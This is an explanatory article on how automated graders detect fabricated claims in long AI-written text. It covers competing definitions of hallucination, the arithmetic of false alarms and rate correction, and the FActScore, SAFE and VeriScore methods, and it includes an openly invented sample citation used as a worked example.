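# Fabrication in long AI-written text: how automated graders flag it and what rates they report

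## What a fabrication flag is and how a rate is computed from flags

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes include invented material in their answers, such as court cases, quotations or scientific papers that don't exist. This is usually called hallucination. *Fabrication* is a narrower term for a specific fact, quotation or source that a model presents as real but that has no basis in the world or in the documents the model was given. A long answer can contain dozens of checkable statements, and checking them by hand is slow, so researchers and AI companies mostly use a *grader*, an automated system that judges another model's text. The grader is usually a language model too, with written instructions and often a search tool. A *fabrication flag* is the grader's verdict that a statement, a source or a whole answer contains something invented.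 Papers and product announcements report the share of flagged items as a model's fabrication rate or hallucination rate.

That number depends on the model, but also on what the grader counts as an invention and on how often the grader is wrong.

### Four sentences, five definitions

Suppose a model, asked about the history of epidemiology, writes this:

> The physician John Snow traced the 1854 cholera outbreak in Soho, London, to a water pump on Broad Street. Snow died in 1868. A 1987 study by Hartwell and Pryce, *Pump Water and Mortality in Soho*, found that people on upper floors died at half the rate of people at street level. In *On the Mode of Communication of Cholera* (1855), Snow named the bacterium *Vibrio cholerae* as the cause of the disease.

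The pump is real. Snow died in 1858, so the date is an ordinary factual error. Hartwell, Pryce and their study are made up for this example, and the figure for upper floors has no basis. Snow's book exists and *Vibrio cholerae* causes cholera, but the book does not name the bacterium. A citation is a *reference failure* if the work does not exist or its details are wrong, and a *content failure* if the work is real but does not say what the text attributes to it.

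We can now apply five definitions in current use to the paragraph. One of them requires a supplied document, so for that one we assume the model was asked to summarise a leaflet on Snow's life that gives the correct date of death but leaves out the Soho outbreak.

| What the grader flags | Pump | Date of death | Hartwell and Pryce | Snow's book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any incorrect statement | no | yes | yes | yes |
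| Anything the supplied leaflet does not support | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Anything inconsistent with the model's training data | no | depends on the data | yes | yes |
| Fabrications | no | no | yes | yes |
| References that do not exist | no | no | yes | no |

The same four sentences score anywhere from 25% to 100%.

Researchers use the term in each row's sense. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, follows the broadest everyday usage and describes hallucinations as "plausible yet incorrect statements". The sense in the leaflet row is older. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term back to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence, and then to summarisation, where a true statement still counted as a hallucination if the source document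 did not support it. The word came to cover factual mistakes in general only later. The paper gives the example of a model that reads that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Summarisation researchers would flag this reply, but question-answering researchers would pass it.

*HAD* (2025), a taxonomy with detection models built on it, distinguishes error from invention most directly. It defines a "fact contradiction" as a claim that established knowledge can refute, such as the wrong date for Snow's death. A "fact fabrication" introduces an entity with no real-world basis, or unverifiable information that does not rest on real-world knowledge. Tools that check reference lists have a narrower task still, but the line between error and invention varies there too. In *HALLMARK*, a benchmark for such tools, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger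 (2026) found that the best-ranked tool depends on how one treats real works cited with wrong details, such as the wrong conference.

The training-data row comes from *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), which separates hallucination from factuality. Factuality is correctness against an outside authority. Hallucination is inconsistency with what the model had access to, either its input (*intrinsic* hallucination) or its training data (*extrinsic* hallucination). If the texts that trained the model mostly said that Snow died in 1868, repeating that date is a factual error but not a hallucination. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. Declining to answer when unsure reduces a model's hallucinations without adding to its knowledge, while giving it better documents can correct its facts. The distinction is also hard to apply, since outsiders rarely know what a model's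 training data contained. *HalluLens* therefore draws its questions from Wikipedia and assumes that every leading model was trained on it.

Mike Caulfield, a writer on digital literacy, calls the word "nearly worthless" in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted in September 2025. Caulfield says it once described models making things up out of nothing, but people then applied it to any error or imperfect summary. He had been looking at wrong answers about a photograph from Google's AI search mode, which had accurately summarised web pages that were wrong. A New York Times editors' note from May 2026, which Willison also reproduces, describes the opposite sort of case. An AI tool had presented its own summary of the views of Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian Conservative leader, as a quotation. The newspaper printed the quotation, which was fabricated whether or not the summary was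 fair.

### The decisions inside a grader

Besides a definition of fabrication, every grader needs a unit to judge, evidence to check it against, a rule for claims it cannot confirm or refute, and a denominator for the rate.

The number of possible flags depends on the unit being graded. The Hartwell and Pryce sentence contains at least two *atomic claims*, or single checkable statements: that such a study reported this finding, and that people on upper floors died at half the rate. A grader that works by the sentence has one item to flag, while one that works by the claim has two and may well flag only the study. Many systems judge claims and then combine the verdicts into verdicts on larger units. *JointCQ* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a detector that searches the web for evidence, counts a sentence as hallucinated if any claim in it is, and a response as hallucinated if any sentence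 is.

Graders differ just as much in the evidence they use. The detector of Xu and colleagues uses the top ten Google snippets for each claim. The long-answer test in HalluLens uses only Wikipedia pages, while the grader of HalluHard, a 2026 benchmark, opens the sources that the answer cites. A grader limited to a few sources can flag correct claims. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, check medical answers against four European cardiology guidelines, then reviewed all 606 of its flags by hand. In 50 of them, the claim was right according to another source and the guidelines did not contradict it. In another 37, the claim followed a different edition of the guideline.

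Researchers differ on how to score claims that the evidence neither confirms nor refutes, like the one about upper floors. Xu and colleagues score these as no hallucination. Bang and colleagues score them as hallucinations in their short-answer test, which is reasonable because every question in it has an answer on Wikipedia. Liu and colleagues would label them "unknown" and not flag them automatically. The choice can change the rate greatly. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) describes an audit of 20,092 claims from encyclopedia articles that language models wrote from memory. As the subjects moved from familiar to obscure, the share of claims confirmed as true fell from 94.0% to 56.0%, while the share shown to be false stayed under 2%. For the obscure articles, the rate is therefore below 2% if unverifiable claims pass and 44% if they do not. *LLMPEDIA* attributes the drop to missing evidence rather than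 more falsehoods. That is plausible, but the audit cannot show that the claims it could not check are true.

An error rate depends on what its denominator includes. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) leaves out any statement with no single factual value to check, such as the judgement that the outlook for the retailer Home Depot is "constructive". Including such statements would lower the rate of any memo with plenty of opinion in it. How refusals are counted matters more. In the short-answer test of Bang and colleagues, the hallucination rate covers only the questions that a model attempted. By that measure, two models from 2024 have similar rates, 48.4% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and 45.2% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. But the Llama model refused 83% of the questions and GPT-4o refused 4%. Measured over all questions, which is also valid, the Llama model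 gave a hallucinated answer about 8% of the time and GPT-4o about 43%. GPT-4o also gave six times as many correct answers.

### From flags to a rate

Even when all of those choices are fixed, the grader's mistakes can still change the rate. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's AI search feature, used two graders to check whether the retrieved comments supported the same 2,000 claims. MiniCheck, a specialised fact-checking model, flagged 28.8% of the claims, and a general language model flagged 11.0%. Only 8.7% of the claims were flagged by both graders, while 31.1% were flagged by at least one.

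The arithmetic for such errors comes from medical screening, and it needs four quantities. The *base rate* is the true share of items that are fabricated. *Sensitivity* is the share of real fabrications that the grader flags, and *specificity* is the share of sound items that it leaves alone. *Precision* is the share of flags that are correct. Flags come from two places: fabrications that the grader catches, and sound items that it flags by mistake. So

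$$\text{flagged rate} = \text{base rate} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \text{base rate}) \times (1 - \text{specificity}).$$

Take 10,000 claims with a base rate of 5%, and a grader with 85% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 425 | 75 | 500 |
| Sound | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| Total | 900 | 9,100 | 10,000 |

The flagged rate is 9%, nearly double the true rate of 5%. Of the 900 flags, 425 are correct, a precision of about 47%, and the other 475 are false alarms. The grader performs acceptably by ordinary standards, but sound claims outnumber fabricated ones by nineteen to one, so wrongly flagging 5% of the sound claims produces more flags than correctly flagging 85% of the fabricated ones.

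Real audits can give similar results. Masimov and colleagues checked 606 flags and found that 284 of them, or 47%, were true hallucinations. They also had a physician, who was not shown any verdicts, review 100 claims that the grader had accepted. From this they estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, with an interval from 0.7% to 6.7%. Most of the genuine errors were near-misses, such as a shifted numerical threshold. After the team merged repeated flags of the same statement, 160 distinct flagged claims remained. Of these, 59 were true hallucinations, and only six of the 59 were fabricated attributions, in which the answer cited a part of the guideline for something it does not contain.

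Precision depends on the base rate, so a figure measured on one kind of text does not carry over to another with a different base rate. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026) shows this outside the study of language models, using a detector of real-world events whose output could be checked against an official index. When the same detector was applied to three pools of candidates, 81.7%, 9.0% and 0.0% of the items in the resulting datasets were false. Kim and colleagues consider reference checkers at a conference where 2% of citations are hallucinated. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which catches 48% of bad references and wrongly flags 5% of good ones, would have the highest precision of the independent tools, at about 16%. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model, catches 91% of bad references but wrongly flags 70% of good ones. On the same reference lists, Gemini would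 therefore flag about 6% of entries and DeepSeek about 71%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the raw rate from an imperfect judge is too high when the true rate is low and too low when the true rate is high. The grader in the worked example overstates true rates below 25% and understates those above it. Its errors also shrink the differences between models. If one model fabricates 5% of its claims and another 10%, this grader flags 9% and 13%, so the second model's rate looks about 1.4 times the first's instead of twice as high.

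### Working back to the base rate

The formula runs backwards. Solving it for the base rate gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978:

$$\text{base rate} = \frac{\text{flagged rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

With the numbers above, that is (0.09 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.04 / 0.80 = 5%.

This estimate requires knowing the grader's sensitivity and specificity. Finding them takes a calibration set, which is a sample of items that both people and the grader have labelled. At low base rates, the estimate depends heavily on specificity. With the same 9% flagged rate and 85% sensitivity, it drops to 2.6% if specificity is 93% and rises to 7.3% if specificity is 97%.

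A medical example from Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, illustrates how much labelling this takes. Among 225 pregnant women in East Africa, 12 (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Correcting for the test's errors lowered the estimate to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself. The standard error is so large mainly because the test's specificity was estimated from only 32 people without the virus. Calibration sets for graders can also be too small. In one example from Lee and colleagues, with a weaker judge, it takes about 200 labelled items to get a confidence interval narrower than ten percentage points, and an interval that wide is too imprecise to be of much use for a rate of 5%.

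The correction can also fail. If the grader flags 3% of claims and its specificity is assumed to be 95%, the estimated rate is −2.5%. Edwards and colleagues interpret an impossible value like this as a sign that the accuracy figures are wrong or do not apply to the data. When sensitivity and specificity add up to barely more than 1, the grader is close to guessing and the denominator is close to zero, so small errors in the inputs cause large errors in the estimate. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studies what happens when a team calibrates a judge on one model's answers and reuses the figures for another's. On biology questions, one judge's sensitivity and specificity summed to 1.09 for answers from Google's Gemma 3 and 1.38 for answers from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Using the same calibration for both can reverse the comparison between the two models, with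 a confidence interval that lies entirely on the wrong side of zero. Ranking model families therefore requires evidence that the grader is about equally accurate on each of them, which a single accuracy figure does not provide.

A flagged rate of zero does not show that a text is free of fabrication, because a grader that cannot recognise fabrication also produces no flags. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a paper on language models that monitor customer-transaction agents, notes that a 0% rate puts no limit on the true rate unless independent human labels are available.

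### From claims to whole responses

Some studies report a *claim-level rate*, the number of flagged claims divided by the number checked. Others report a *response-level rate*, the share of responses with at least one flag. The two rates differ greatly for long texts. Suppose 1% of claims are fabricated, each independently of the others, and a response contains 50 claims. The chance that none are fabricated is 0.99^50, or about 0.61, so about 39% of responses contain a fabrication. With 10 claims per response the figure is about 10%, and with 200 it is 87%. A model that writes longer answers will therefore have a higher response-level rate than one that writes shorter answers, even if their claims are equally reliable.

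The weak assumption here is that fabrications occur independently. At a claim-level rate of 1%, responses of 50 claims average half a fabrication each. If fabrications always came five to a response, only one response in ten would have any, for a response-level rate of 10%, and the claim-level rate would still be 1%.

Real errors seem to cluster. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), a test of AI tools on journalists' document queries, found hallucinations in 12 of a small sample of 40 responses. The breakdown by severity implies about 36 hallucinations, an average of three per affected response. If these were scattered at random, they would have appeared in nearly 60% of the responses, about twice the 30% observed.

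*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) describes one way errors can bunch together, called snowballing, in which a model commits to an early mistake and then makes more false claims to justify it. GPT-4 could identify 87% of its own mistakes when asked about them separately, so many of them did not come from ignorance. The models tested are now old, and later evidence is mixed. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) cites earlier work in which errors grew more common later in a text, but reports no systematic rise in its own data. Errors can also bunch without snowballing, because a response on an obscure subject tends to have more wrong claims throughout.

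False alarms also accumulate across a response. A grader with 95% specificity per claim, judging a response of 50 sound claims, will flag at least one of them about 92% of the time if its mistakes are independent. Its specificity at the response level is then about 8%, so using 95% in the correction formula for a response-level rate would give a meaningless result. *Catching One in Five* has a similar mismatch. It measured sensitivity by type of failure, but the formula required sensitivity by conversational turn, so it offers its corrected rates only as an order-of-magnitude illustration.

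## FActScore and SAFE: checking a long text one claim at a time

FActScore (2023) and SAFE (2024) established the usual method for grading long answers. Each system splits a text into single statements, searches for evidence on each, and reports how many the evidence supports. Both therefore flag any unsupported statement, whether or not it is fabricated.

Researchers who evaluate summaries had been breaking them into small units of content since at least 2004, and others had built datasets such as FEVER (2018) for checking one claim at a time against Wikipedia. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) applied both ideas to long texts written by language models. It found whole sentences too coarse a unit, because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. A grader that fails every sentence containing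 an error would give the same score to a biography with one wrong date per sentence as to one that is wrong throughout.

### Biographies against Wikipedia

Min and colleagues chose biographies because they consist mostly of specific, checkable statements and because Wikipedia covers people well. They picked 183 people with Wikipedia pages, from four world regions and five levels of fame, and asked OpenAI's InstructGPT and ChatGPT, as well as Perplexity, for a biography of each. Only Perplexity searched the web. InstructGPT then split every sentence into atomic claims, which the paper calls *atomic facts*, and human annotators corrected the splits. Other annotators checked each fact against English Wikipedia and labelled it supported, not supported or irrelevant.

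One sentence in a biography of the entertainer Ylona Garcia said she had appeared in the TV shows *ASAP*, whose full name it gave, *Wansapanataym Presents: Annika PINTAsera* and *Maalaala Mo Kaya*. The sentence contained eight atomic facts. The annotators found support for four: that Garcia had appeared in various TV shows, that she had appeared in *ASAP*, that *ASAP* is a TV show, and what its name stands for. They found no support for her appearances in the other two shows. They marked the remaining two facts, that each of those programmes is a TV show, as irrelevant because these matter only if Garcia appeared in the programmes. The sentence therefore scores 4 out of 8, or 50%.

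In general, for a response $y$ with atomic facts $A_y$ and a knowledge source $C$,

$$f(y) = \frac{\text{number of facts in } A_y \text{ that } C \text{ supports}}{|A_y|}.$$

A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts it answers, so refusals are excluded. The definition assumes that nobody can dispute whether the source supports a fact, that the source does not contradict itself, and that all facts matter equally. For example, the fact that *ASAP* is a TV show counts as much as a criminal conviction would.

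| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts answered | 99.5% | 85.8% | 90.7% |
| Facts per answer | 26.3 | 34.7 | 40.8 |
| Supported (FActScore) | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| Not supported | 43.4% | 32.1% | 12.2% |
| Irrelevant | 14.1% | 9.7% | 16.3% |

The last two rows follow from the label counts that Min and colleagues report, and they matter when converting a FActScore into an error rate. Subtracting Perplexity's score from 100% gives 28.5%, but more than half of that is irrelevant text, which Perplexity often copied from search results about something else. Only 12.2% of its facts were relevant but unsupported.

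The label "not supported" covers several kinds of claims. Min and colleagues examined 30 of Perplexity's unsupported facts. Wikipedia directly contradicted 13 of them. For another seven, the annotators inferred the error from missing information, as when neither an actress's page nor a film's page mentioned the other. Five were subjective statements, three were annotation mistakes, one was irrelevant, and in one case Wikipedia contradicted itself. Fabrications are likely to be among the errors inferred from missing information, since Wikipedia usually has no page refuting an event that never happened. But obscure true facts end up there too. When the team searched the whole web for 30 unsupported ChatGPT facts about little-known people, it found support for three, including the title of a memoir listed on Google Books.

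The score also depends heavily on which people the model writes about. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the most famous people to 16% for the most obscure.

### How well the automatic version matched

Checking one biography by hand cost about $4, so Min and colleagues built an automated grader to estimate the score. It retrieves five passages from the person's Wikipedia page, gives them to a language model along with the atomic fact, and asks whether the fact is true. One version adds a second test, which hides each word of the fact in turn and measures how well a model that draws on Wikipedia can predict the hidden word. That version accepts a fact only if it passes both tests.

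| FActScore according to | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| Small LLaMA model, both tests | 41.1% | 58.7% | 61.6% |
| ChatGPT, retrieved passages only | 47.6% | 65.1% | 72.3% |

The paper's figure of under two percentage points for the estimator's error holds if one picks the better version for each system, but knowing which is better requires human labels. The LLaMA version is very close for the two OpenAI models but ten points too low for Perplexity, so it shrinks Perplexity's lead over ChatGPT from 13 points to three. Both versions still rank the three systems correctly.

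A grader can also estimate the overall rate accurately while flagging many of the wrong facts. On ChatGPT's biographies, the ChatGPT grader was better at picking out individual unsupported facts. Its F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, was 80, against 71 for the LLaMA version. But its estimate of the overall rate was worse, because it mostly erred by accepting facts that Wikipedia did not support. The LLaMA version made more mistakes, but its misses and false alarms roughly cancelled out. This makes it good enough for comparing averages, but much less useful to an editor deciding which sentence to cut.

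The team then ran the estimator on biographies of 500 other people, written by twelve models. FActScore gives no extra credit for including more facts. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored about the same, although GPT-4 supplied 61 facts per biography and ChatGPT 37. Two small open models, Alpaca and Vicuna, also scored about the same as each other, with 17 and 51 facts.

### SAFE and LongFact

Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind took the method beyond biographies and Wikipedia in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). They had GPT-4 write a set of 2,280 prompts on 38 topics, called LongFact, and built a grader called SAFE, short for Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator. According to DailyAI, SAFE ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a cheap OpenAI model of the time. It works in five steps:

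1. The model splits the response into atomic facts. It uses FActScore's instructions almost unchanged, as Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, point out.
2. It rewrites each fact so that the fact makes sense alone. "She has appeared in *ASAP*" would become something like "Ylona Garcia has appeared in the TV show *ASAP*".
3. It decides whether the fact is relevant to the prompt and drops it if not.
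4. It writes a Google query, reads the short text snippets that come back, and writes another query in the light of them, five times in all.
5. It decides whether the search results support the fact.

SAFE needs the rewriting step because it checks facts by searching Google, and a search for "she has appeared in *ASAP*" is of little use without the person's name. FActScore compares every fact with one known page, so a pronoun like "she" does little harm there.

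### Why precision alone rewards short answers

A model that states a single correct fact gets a perfect FActScore. In longer answers, later claims also tend to be less accurate. Min and colleagues saw this in all three systems and suggested that it happens because models mention well-known facts first and because early errors lead to more errors.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, tested both explanations on GPT-4o. In 100-word biographies, 94.5% of the facts had support, compared with 90.5% in 500-word ones. They then falsified the opening sentence of each biography, for instance by changing the date of birth, and let the model continue. After a false opening, 91.2% of the later facts had support, compared with 90.8% after the original one, so the error did not spread. But accuracy fell more when the model kept writing about one topic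 than when it moved between several, so the likelier cause is that the model runs out of things it knows well. Asking the same model for more detail therefore raises the error rate.

LongFact's scoring rule, F1@K, tries to balance accuracy against coverage. Let $S$ be the number of supported facts in a response and $|A|$ the number of all its facts. Then

$$P = \frac{S}{|A|}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K}, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2 P R_K}{P + R_K},$$

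with a score of zero if $S = 0$. $P$ is the share supported, as in FActScore. $K$ is the number of supported facts at which an answer counts as complete, and the researcher chooses it.

With $K = 32$, an answer with five facts, all supported, has $P = 1$ and $R_K = 0.16$, for a score of 0.27. An answer with 80 facts, half of them unsupported, has $P = 0.5$ and $R_K = 1$, for a score of 0.67. The second answer scores much higher despite its 40 unsupported facts. That may be reasonable for measuring overall usefulness, but you can learn very little about fabrication from F1@K unless $P$ is reported beside it.

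The score also depends on $K$, which Song and colleagues set to the median number of facts across all the models they compared. A model's score can therefore fall because the other models write more. In their tests, one version of GPT-3.5 scored 56.0 and a later version 43.5. They attributed the drop to shorter answers, since the later version wrote about nine sentences per answer and the earlier one 16.

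### Was SAFE better than human annotators?

Wei and colleagues ran SAFE on roughly 16,000 facts that humans had already labeled. SAFE agreed with the human labels 72% of the time, according to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*. In a sample of 100 disagreements, a re-check found SAFE right in 76. The paper described this as superhuman performance at about a twentieth of the cost.

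If SAFE and the annotators were right whenever they agreed, these figures imply an accuracy of about 93% for SAFE (72% + 0.76 × 28%) and at most 79% for the annotators. But nobody re-checked the agreed labels in that sample, and any shared errors would lower both numbers.

A bigger problem with the comparison is that the annotators and SAFE used different evidence. The human labels came from the FActScore biographies, and Min and colleagues had told their annotators to judge by Wikipedia alone, while SAFE could search all of Google. Suppose SAFE finds the memoir on Google Books and the annotator, going by Wikipedia, marks the claim unsupported. A re-check that accepts any evidence on the web would count this as a win for SAFE, even though the annotator followed the instructions correctly. This probably accounts for only part of the gap, since Min and colleagues found outside support for just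 three of the 30 unsupported facts they re-checked.

Most facts also had only one annotator. Min and colleagues assigned two people to 10% of the biographies, and the pairs agreed on 88% to 96% of labels. So SAFE was compared with individual annotators' labels, including their mistakes, rather than with a panel's consensus.

Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the field's claims, objected that "superhuman" might only mean "better than an underpaid crowd worker". This is a little unfair to the annotators, who were freelancers with fact-checking experience, had passed a two-hour test and earned $15 to $25 an hour. But Marcus is right that the design includes no comparison with experts who have the same search tools and enough time.

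In a later, fairer test, Zhao and colleagues gave three annotators full access to the internet and took their majority verdict on 786 biographical facts. SAFE agreed with that verdict on 84.5% of the facts, and FActScore's automatic grader on 70.0%. SAFE's rate is well below the 93% above, though the samples differ. When run one step at a time, SAFE took 29 minutes and cost $0.49 per response, about an eighth of the $4 per biography that Min and colleagues paid human annotators.

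In the original design, SAFE beat a single freelancer who checked biographies using only Wikipedia. It was therefore a good, cheap substitute for that kind of labelling, but the results do not show that it was better than a careful human fact-checker.

### How the split changes the score

The sentence about Ylona Garcia gets very different scores depending on how a grader splits it into facts and how it treats the irrelevant ones. The table uses the same annotators' verdicts in every row except the last, where a grader looks up the two irrelevant facts in isolation and finds that both programmes are TV shows.

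| Split and counting rule | Supported | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence as one unit | 0 of 1 | 0% |
| One claim per TV show | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| Eight facts, irrelevant ones count against the model (FActScore) | 4 of 8 | 50% |
| Eight facts, irrelevant ones dropped (as in SAFE) | 4 of 6 | 67% |
| Eight facts, each checked by itself | 6 of 8 | 75% |

The text contains the same two unsupported appearances in every row. Finer splits raise the score here because they produce easy facts, such as *ASAP* being a TV show. They can also count a single error several times. In an example from Song and colleagues, SAFE divides a phrase about Longwood House into four overlapping claims: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world. If it were not a Napoleonic museum, three of the four claims would be false.

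The effect also appears across whole datasets. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) applied several splitting methods to the same biographies and got different FActScores, so two models' scores are comparable only if the same method was used to split both models' texts. A higher score is not evidence of a better split either, since the method that did far better than the others on the paper's measure of split quality produced a lower FActScore than most of them. The paper recommends discarding any claim that the original sentence does not support, which at least keeps the splitter from adding errors.

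### Objections and replies

SAFE extracts every statement, including ones that can't be fact-checked, such as "I am 1000% better", and marks the model down for any it cannot support. Song and colleagues built VeriScore to fix this. It extracts only *verifiable claims*, which describe a single event or state with enough detail to identify it, and skips advice, opinion and fiction. Annotators who compared the two systems' lists of claims preferred VeriScore's in 93% of 360 judgements. VeriScore also leaves out SAFE's relevance check. On five texts, that check had removed 11% of 211 claims, and more than half of the removed claims were relevant.

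But this remedy deals with opinions, not with factual claims that a search fails to settle. Song and colleagues had people judge 320 extracted claims against Google results. The results supported 176, contradicted nine and left 135 undecided. VeriScore labels both of the last two groups "unsupported". On this sample it would flag 45% of the claims, and only one in 16 of those flags would rest on evidence against the claim. This is a serious weakness in measuring a fabrication rate, because the flagged claims surely include inventions but the label doesn't identify which claims were invented.

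Another complaint is that Google's snippets omit tables, footnotes and most of the page, so a true claim can look unsupported. The grader in *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) opens the page instead, and the paper reports that it agreed with people on 87.9% of content judgements, against 81.8% for SAFE. Song and colleagues read the full pages behind the snippets for 15 undecided claims, but this settled only one. Two others were too vague to check, and further searching on the remaining 12 found only one weak contradiction. Opening the page probably helps most when the text cites a source, as HalluHard requires, because without a citation the search may never have found the right page.

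Splitting can also remove context that a claim needs. Zhao and colleagues mention the fragment "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford", which nobody can check without knowing the film. SAFE repairs such fragments afterwards, which takes an extra model call for each one. VeriScore shows the extractor up to three sentences before the current one and one after, so that it can fill in names from the start. This works for pronouns but less well for arguments. Song and colleagues give the example of a claim that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct rather than political disagreement. Splitting this claim loses its point, but no snippet is likely to confirm it whole.

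The most serious objection to checking claims one at a time is that a text can be false even when each fact, checked separately, is true. For example, a text might claim that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship solidified his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. A grader can confirm the victory and the reputation without checking whether the victory solidified the reputation. VeriScore keeps such a claim whole, but Song and colleagues concede that long claims like this often end up undecided.

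In a starker case from the FActScore data, a system asked for a biography of John Estes instead described William Estes, an actor in the police drama *Blue Bloods*. FActScore's annotators marked all four facts in the sentence irrelevant, so it scored zero. SAFE's relevance check, if it worked as intended, would drop all four and leave nothing to penalise. A grader that checked each fact without regard to the prompt would give the sentence full marks. Only FActScore's zero reflects what a reader would think of a biography of the wrong person.

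Omissions are even harder to handle. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England that contains nothing false, but explains how she lost her place in the succession without explaining how she regained it to become queen. F1@K would lower the biography's score for being short, but adding any other supported facts would raise the score, even if they didn't fill this gap.

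### What newer pipelines changed

Some work since 2024 has tried to make grading cheaper. Grading 400 GPT-4o answers with VeriScore on commercial models cost $1,038, or about $2.60 each, not far below what Min and colleagues paid people per biography. Song and colleagues therefore trained small open models for the same steps, and *VeriFastScore* (2025) built a faster metric on top of theirs. Zhao and colleagues' grader, BAFE, checks each fact against a Wikipedia page and searches Google only for the facts that fail, with one query each. It agreed with their annotators on 89.3% of facts, more than SAFE did, at about a seventh of the cost. SAFE's extra queries mostly returned duplicates and distracting material. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore, with GPT-5 as the grading model.

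Other work has focused on the early steps of writing the claims and queries. VeriScore searches Google for the whole claim. In JointCQ, Xu and colleagues instead trained one model to write each claim together with a search query for it, so that the query can target the doubtful part, such as the year a building was finished. They generated training examples with a larger model, then filtered them. Each claim had to follow from the question and answer and make sense alone, and the claims together had to cover everything checkable. Each query had to be relevant, short and natural enough for Google. Lost context was by far the most common fault, even with a strong model writing the claims. Only 62% of the first batch of claims made sense alone, while more than 90% of items passed each of the other tests.

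When Xu and colleagues used the claims themselves as search queries, as VeriScore does, the F1 score for finding hallucinated sentences dropped by 4.8 points. They also tested the verifier separately. Given the search results, it matched human labels on 91% of the claims that people could decide, but the full system judged whole responses correctly only 74% of the time on their main test set. They conclude that the bottleneck is extraction and search rather than the verdict, though small verdict errors also add up over a response with many claims.

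HallDetect, from Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, makes nearly the opposite choice about wording. It checks a response against a supplied document, without any web search, and its extractor copies claims word for word. This prevents a model from quietly correcting an error while rephrasing it. A small classifier then compares each claim with the document cut into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces. The claim's score is the highest probability of support in any piece minus the highest probability of contradiction in any piece. For $n$ claims with scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, all positive, the hallucination score of the response is

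$$1 - \sqrt[n]{s_1 s_2 \cdots s_n},$$

and the system flags the response if this exceeds 0.5. If any single claim scores zero or less, it flags the response regardless of the rest.

That last rule makes the system sensitive. On a set of news summaries, it caught at least 96% of the unfaithful ones, while the same classifier applied to whole summaries caught 52%. The system also raises many false alarms. Around 60% of its flags were correct on the news summaries, and only 21% to 22% were correct on dialogue summaries.

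The rule also treats invented details rather arbitrarily. A detail that the document neither supports nor contradicts scores close to zero. If a response has nine claims at 0.9 and one such detail at +0.01, it gets 0.43 and passes. If the detail scores −0.01 instead, the response gets 1 and fails. According to Oukelmoun and colleagues, the main bottleneck is a different weakness, which is that the classifier reads pronouns as contradictions when they are separated from the names they refer to. SAFE's rewriting step was meant to fix this problem, which returns when a system doesn't rephrase claims.

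### LongFact near its floor

LongFact has become too easy for strong models. Fan and colleagues note that the GPT-5 family has a hallucination rate of around 1% on it even without web browsing. In the *Nature* passage reprinted in Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do*, the offline figures are 1.4% for GPT-5 and 1.1% for the older GPT-4o. The test can still identify a weak model, since OpenAI's o3 had a rate of 7.9%, but it can't rank the top two. A grader that wrongly flagged one sound claim in a hundred would report about 1% for a model that made no errors, and slight differences in phrasing between two models could produce a gap of 0.3 points. None of the human comparisons above shows a grader close to accurate enough to rule out errors of this size.

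## The rates OpenAI and Anthropic publish for their own models

A language model wrote LongFact's questions, so an error rate of about 1% on them is weak evidence of how accurate ChatGPT's answers to its users are. OpenAI therefore also grades answers to prompts like the ones its users send, and publishes the results in *system cards*, the technical reports that accompany new models. Between August 2025 and September 2026, it changed both the prompts and which figures it reported. Anthropic also publishes system cards for its Claude models, but it tests for different kinds of hallucination.

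### Everyday prompts and a grader with web access

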